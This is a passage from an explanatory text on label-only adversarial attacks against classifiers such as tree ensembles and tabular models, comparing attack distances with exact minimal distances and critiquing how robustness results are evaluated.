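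Such a boundary has zero curvature almost everywhere, but a local normal is a poor guide to the nearest boundary point. If the steps follow a diagonal plane in 784 dimensions, each local normal has a cosine similarity of only 1/√784 ≈ 0.036 with the plane's normal. An attacker at the corner of a box may also have to move away from the original input before getting closer to it. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) gives a two-dimensional example in which an attack that follows the boundary stops at such a corner, although another box contains a closer adversarial example.

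Tree ensembles are useful test cases because the exact minimal distance can be calculated. The method describes the trees as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. This needs full access to the model and can be slow. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) gives a time of up to an hour for one example.

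Zhang and colleagues compared exact distances with the results of several attacks on gradient-boosted trees, ensembles that add trees one by one to correct earlier errors. Their own attack uses the structure of the trees and changes the leaf of one tree at a time. The table gives average Euclidean distances, with features scaled to 0–1. Models labelled "robust" were trained to increase the minimal distance.

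| Dataset and training | Exact minimum | Tree-based attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, normal | 0.280 | 0.283 | 0.310 | 0.370 |
| Breast cancer, robust | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.449 |
| MNIST, normal | 0.043 | 0.072 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| MNIST, robust | 0.670 | 0.932 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST, normal | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.870 | 0.581 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 0.233 | 0.310 | 1.67 | 1.34 |

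On the normally trained MNIST model, HopSkipJumpAttack ended 34 times as far from the original image as the nearest adversarial example. A small query budget doesn't explain this, because the batch sizes given for the attack imply 40 iterations, or about 17,000 probes. By calculation, if the decision boundary were a plane in 784 dimensions, that many probes would bring the attack almost exactly to the nearest point.

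Robust training increased the exact distance on MNIST by a factor of about 16, but it only doubled the distance found by HopSkipJumpAttack. The attack can also rank models incorrectly. By its distances, the normally trained MNIST model looks slightly more robust than the robustly trained Fashion-MNIST model (1.45 compared with 1.34), but the MNIST model's exact distance is less than a fifth of the Fashion-MNIST model's.

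If an attack with more knowledge of a system finds a much closer adversarial example than a label-only attack does, the system looked more robust than it is because it was hard to measure with labels. Showing that a system is robust requires the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, or a proof that none exists within a given distance. Without either, restarting the attack from different points can at least show that it gets stuck, because the runs will end at different distances.

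### Features that can't change continuously

Many tables combine numbers, such as income, with categories, such as type of employment. No value lies halfway between two types of employment, so a boundary in such data has no normal in the usual sense. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) replace the normal with a ranking of features by SHAP value, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

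Their attack picks one feature at a time, and is more likely to pick features with larger SHAP values. It changes a number by a random amount, and moves the result back into the valid range if it falls outside. It replaces a category with another valid one, preferably one with a similar SHAP value. Once the label changes, the attack does a binary search between the last correctly labelled input and the first wrongly labelled one, using the nearest valid category wherever a midpoint doesn't exist. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values one by one, and keeps each move that leaves the label wrong. The result is a local minimum, because undoing two changes together might leave the label wrong even when undoing either one alone does not.

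The paper describes the attack as needing only labels, but doesn't explain how an attacker without scores would get the SHAP values. Calculating them takes many evaluations of a model, and the paper's analysis of how many queries the attack needs covers only the search.

With at most ten iterations, the attack succeeded on more than 95% of inputs for every combination of model and dataset. For boosted trees (XGBoost), the rate was 95.8% on credit card approvals and 100% on records of Titanic passengers. These rates are hard to interpret because the results don't include the size of the changes or the total number of queries. On the credit card and forest cover data, every model except the untuned language model RoBERTa averaged exactly ten iterations. If the attack stops when it succeeds, as described, every success in those cases must have come on the tenth iteration.

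Two of the datasets also make poor tests of robustness, because changing a feature can change the correct answer. One contains finished games of tic-tac-toe, and the other contains weights and distances on a balance scale. If an attack moves a weight outwards and the model then predicts that the scale tips the other way, the model may be right. Kazoom and colleagues report 100% success on both datasets for all models, but don't separate such cases from real errors.

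For small categorical inputs, an evaluator can test every small change instead of finding a substitute for the boundary's normal. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares with three possible states each, so there are 18 ways to change one square and 144 ways to change two. Checking them all takes 162 label queries and determines whether one or two changes can alter the label. The evaluator can then discard boards that are impossible or whose correct label has changed.
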